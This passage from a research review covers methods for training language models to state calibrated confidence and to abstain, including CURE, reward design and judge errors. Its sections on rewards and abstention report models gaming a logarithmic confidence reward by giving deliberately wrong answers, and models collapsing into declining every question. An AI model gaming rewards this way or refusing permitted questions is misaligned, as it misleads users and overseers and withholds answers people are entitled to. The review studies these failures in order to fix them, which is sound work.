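Wu and colleagues also tested whether calibration learned in mathematics carries over to facts. After training only on mathematics, the same 4-billion-parameter model still answered just 6% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which still means severe overconfidence. The researchers also prompted leading models of 2025 for a confidence, without training them. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.84, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning 0.78, Grok 4 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro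 0.56. The comparison doesn't show what training caused these large differences in how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### CURE

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to choose its claims before it writes the final text. Their method, CURE, has the model list possible claims in its reasoning, explain how sure it is of each, and rate that confidence from 0 to 1. The model then restates the claims as a list in which each makes sense alone.

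The prompt used to create training data includes a worked example about the Haymarket riot of 1886. In it, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before the riot has a confidence of 0.4, while the claim that they killed several has a confidence of 0.95. The format therefore also shows the model that it can replace a doubtful detail with a vaguer statement.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and had three stages:

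1. **Format.** The model learns the format from 2,987 examples. VeriScore checks their claims, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, corrects the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. **Calibration.** The model answers each prompt four times. Llama 3.3 70B takes the answer with the worst Brier score and corrects its confidences and the reasons given for them, leaving the claims unchanged. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version.
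3. **Factuality.** GRPO rewards the model for supported claims and penalises unsupported ones.

With z equal to 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, the reward in the third stage is:

reward = sum over claims of (z − 0.6)

An answer that breaks the format or fails the checks for relevance, checkability and consistency gets −1 instead. Each supported claim adds 0.4 and each unsupported one subtracts 0.6. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be supported. An answer with all ten claims about Marten would get 0, one with only the seven claims that have a confidence of at least 0.5 would get 1.8, and one with only "Marten was a cyclist" would get 0.4.

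The constant controls how cautious the model becomes. A value of 0 would remove the penalty for false claims, while a value of 1 would remove the reward for true ones, so the model would do best to avoid errors by saying as little as the other checks allow. In tests, a value of 1 reduced coverage, and 0.6 gave the best balance between accuracy and coverage.

The third stage could easily undo the second by teaching the model to sound sure of everything. Liu and Wang therefore mask the confidence tokens, so the reward directly changes how the model writes the claims but not the confidence numbers or the reasons for them. Training can still affect confidence indirectly because the same parameters produce all the tokens.

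They also tried to teach accuracy and calibration together by adding 1 − (z − p)² to the reward for each claim with confidence p. About 95% of the model's confidences were then above 0.9. As more claims became correct, the reward usually favored high confidence, and differences in reward between answers depended mostly on how many claims were correct. The best AUROC on FactBench from joint training was 0.62, compared with 0.67 for CURE. Wu and colleagues used a similar reward successfully, but applied it to one overall confidence per answer.

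After training, a program keeps only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the model turns them into text that includes each claim's confidence. The program would keep the same three claims from Marten's biography as conformal filtering did.

### More accurate biographies without better confidence

On biographies, CURE raised accuracy by 20 points but made both calibration and ranking slightly worse than the original model's. On FactBench, calibration and ranking both improved. The rows below show the effect of each successive stage.

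| Stage | Biographies: accuracy (%) | Biographies: calibration error | Biographies: AUROC | FactBench: calibration error | FactBench: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.162 | 0.541 |
| Fine-tuning for format | 51.5 | 0.361 | 0.620 | 0.137 | 0.563 |
| Reinforcement learning for format | 49.2 | 0.438 | 0.618 | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Calibration | 64.7 | 0.195 | 0.688 | 0.159 | 0.648 |
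| Factuality | 65.9 | 0.189 | 0.676 | 0.136 | 0.667 |

Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good calibration on biographies to uniformly low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. Uniformly low confidence may explain the calibration error but not the AUROC, which would be near 0.5 if every claim had the same confidence.

A more likely reason is that the starting points differed. The original model's confidence came from its word probabilities, which already separated true from false claims fairly well in biographies but hardly at all on FactBench. CURE reached an AUROC of about 0.67 on both, so only the FactBench score had much room to improve. The results for Qwen3 4B fit this explanation. Its AUROC on biographies rose from 0.51 to 0.67 with CURE, even though only 24.6% of its claims there were supported.

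Removing easy errors can also lower AUROC. Marten's ten claims have an AUROC of 0.96. If the model learned to omit the three false claims with the lowest confidence, precision would rise from 60% to 86%, but AUROC over the remaining seven would fall to 0.83 because the only false claim left would be the one with the highest confidence. Part of CURE's small drop may have the same cause.

The calibration stage improved biography accuracy the most, although its training pairs differed only in confidence and contained no new facts. Better confidence scores may have led the model to choose safer claims, or allowed the 0.8 threshold to remove more false ones. Learning the format had made calibration worse, and this stage reversed most of that decline. The resulting biographies are more accurate, but their remaining errors are about as hard for a reader to find as before.

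### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

A badly designed confidence reward can train a model to favor wrong answers. When the logarithmic rule is the only reward, a false statement with zero confidence gets the same reward as a true one with full confidence, and is much easier to produce. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B with this rule on mathematics and reading questions, and the model's accuracy fell almost to zero.

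Adding one point for a correct answer doesn't fully remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If the model has a 50% chance of being right and says so, its expected reward is 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence gets about zero. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. If the reward is instead one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the confidence, an honest attempt always has an expected reward above zero.

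Tan and colleagues tested this on reading questions with two source passages removed, so that the model sometimes had to rely on its own knowledge. The results, as percentages of questions answered correctly, were:

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic rule | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0 | 9.6 |
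| Correctness minus the squared error | 63.2 | 20.3 |

The flawed rewards did the most relative harm on hard questions, which suggests they could especially harm answers about obscure entities. But the effect varied between datasets and was slight when the reading questions included all their passages.

LoVeC uses a logarithmic rule without a reward for correctness, so in principle it has this weakness, but Zhang and colleagues found that their models' factual accuracy and answer length did not drop. LoVeC's other reward terms and single round of reinforcement learning may have prevented the problem, which could still appear with longer training.

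The choice of reward also affects whether a model tends to be overconfident. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and these usually reduced overconfidence. But the most asymmetric of these rewards lowered accuracy on one set of easier mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it did not favour wrong answers.

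### When a model learns to decline everything

A reward for abstaining that suits one model can make another stop answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on medical multiple-choice questions. Granite 3.3 2B never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. At 0.3, Qwen3 4B abstained on 41% of questions and got only 10.3% wrong.

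Reinforcement learning failed in the opposite way on open-ended questions, because the models said "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost no such answers to reinforce. Fine-tuning first can supply them. Yang and colleagues likewise found that DPO without prior fine-tuning didn't teach a model to hedge effectively.

A model that almost always abstains rarely attempts an answer, so training has few chances to reward it for answering. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning, the update shrinks along with the share of outcomes other than abstention. Developers often add a term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) finds that this term weakens by the same factor.

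Arora and colleagues replace the average reward with an objective that keeps a strong signal near collapse. For a caution level k between 0 and 1, the model maximises:

(1 − k) × ln P(correct) + k × ln(1 − P(wrong))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so a model that always abstains incurs a very large penalty. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the lowest caution level and 8.9% at the highest tested. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 points.

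*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard, a penalty for abstaining on a question that has an answer. Without the penalty, the model declined to answer far too often and its accuracy fell sharply. But when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, the penalty again encourages guessing.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* explains why the method with a threshold in the prompt failed. GRPO usually divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose half of a group's answers are abstentions and half are wrong. Their rewards are 0 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 0 and −9 at 90%, but after the division they are +1 and −1 in both cases, which removes the difference in penalty between the thresholds.

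Removing the division and limiting the largest penalties solved this. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%. The gain was much smaller on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, the model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model fell short by 37 points after either kind of training. According to the paper, errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves few correct answers to separate from wrong ones. But missing knowledge is also the best reason to abstain, so this is a serious weakness for use with obscure entities.

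These abstention experiments concern single answers. In a biography, the same kind of collapse could lead a model to hedge every claim or make almost no claims.

### When the judge is wrong

All the long-answer methods train the model on the judge's mistakes. If Wikipedia doesn't mention a true claim about an obscure person, LoGU may teach the model to say it doesn't know, LoVeC may teach it to give the sentence a low score, and CURE may teach it to leave the claim out. Suppose a kind of claim is true 80% of the time, but the evidence source contains only 70% of the true ones. Even a judge that checked claims against the source perfectly would accept only 56% of them. CURE's cutoff is 60%, so the model would get a higher reward for omitting these claims, even though most of them are true.

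Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. GPT-4o was too expensive to use throughout GRPO training, so the judge was a copy of the model being trained. In the DPO version, replacing GPT-4o's labels with the model's own made the results slightly worse, but they were still better than those based on agreement among repeated answers. A small model can evidently be a useful judge when it is given the evidence. The test doesn't show what happens when the evidence is incomplete.

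### What the reader receives

| Method | How the answer shows uncertainty | Effect on true claims |
|---|---|---|
| LoGU | Hedges on some facts, others omitted | 31% fewer in Mistral's biographies |
| LoVeC | A number after every sentence | Accuracy and length about the same |
| Claim-level behavioural calibration | Doubtful steps highlighted | None removed, tested only on mathematics |
| CURE | Doubtful claims omitted, a number on the rest | More lost as the threshold rises |

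Hedges are easy to understand. They can also show that an important fact, such as a birth date, is missing, which people who rated LoGU's answers valued. Numerical confidence estimates are more useful to software and to readers who want to choose their own threshold. Leaving out uncertain claims protects readers who would ignore hedges or numbers, but they can't tell whether the model lacked a fact or the fact was unimportant.

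CURE improved accuracy on FactRBench without a large loss of coverage, but that benchmark's lists of facts are a weak test of answers about obscure people. The biography tests of LoGU and LoVeC include people of varying prominence, but their main results are averages over everyone. Liu and Wu found that such averages can hide large errors about little-documented people. In long answers on UNCLE, Llama 3 8B left most unknown facts unhedged even after training with LoGU.

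The long-answer experiments also used models with at most 9 billion parameters, which often lack the facts altogether. Training one of the largest models to omit any claim it is initially unsure of could make it leave out stored facts that it would have recalled with more reasoning.
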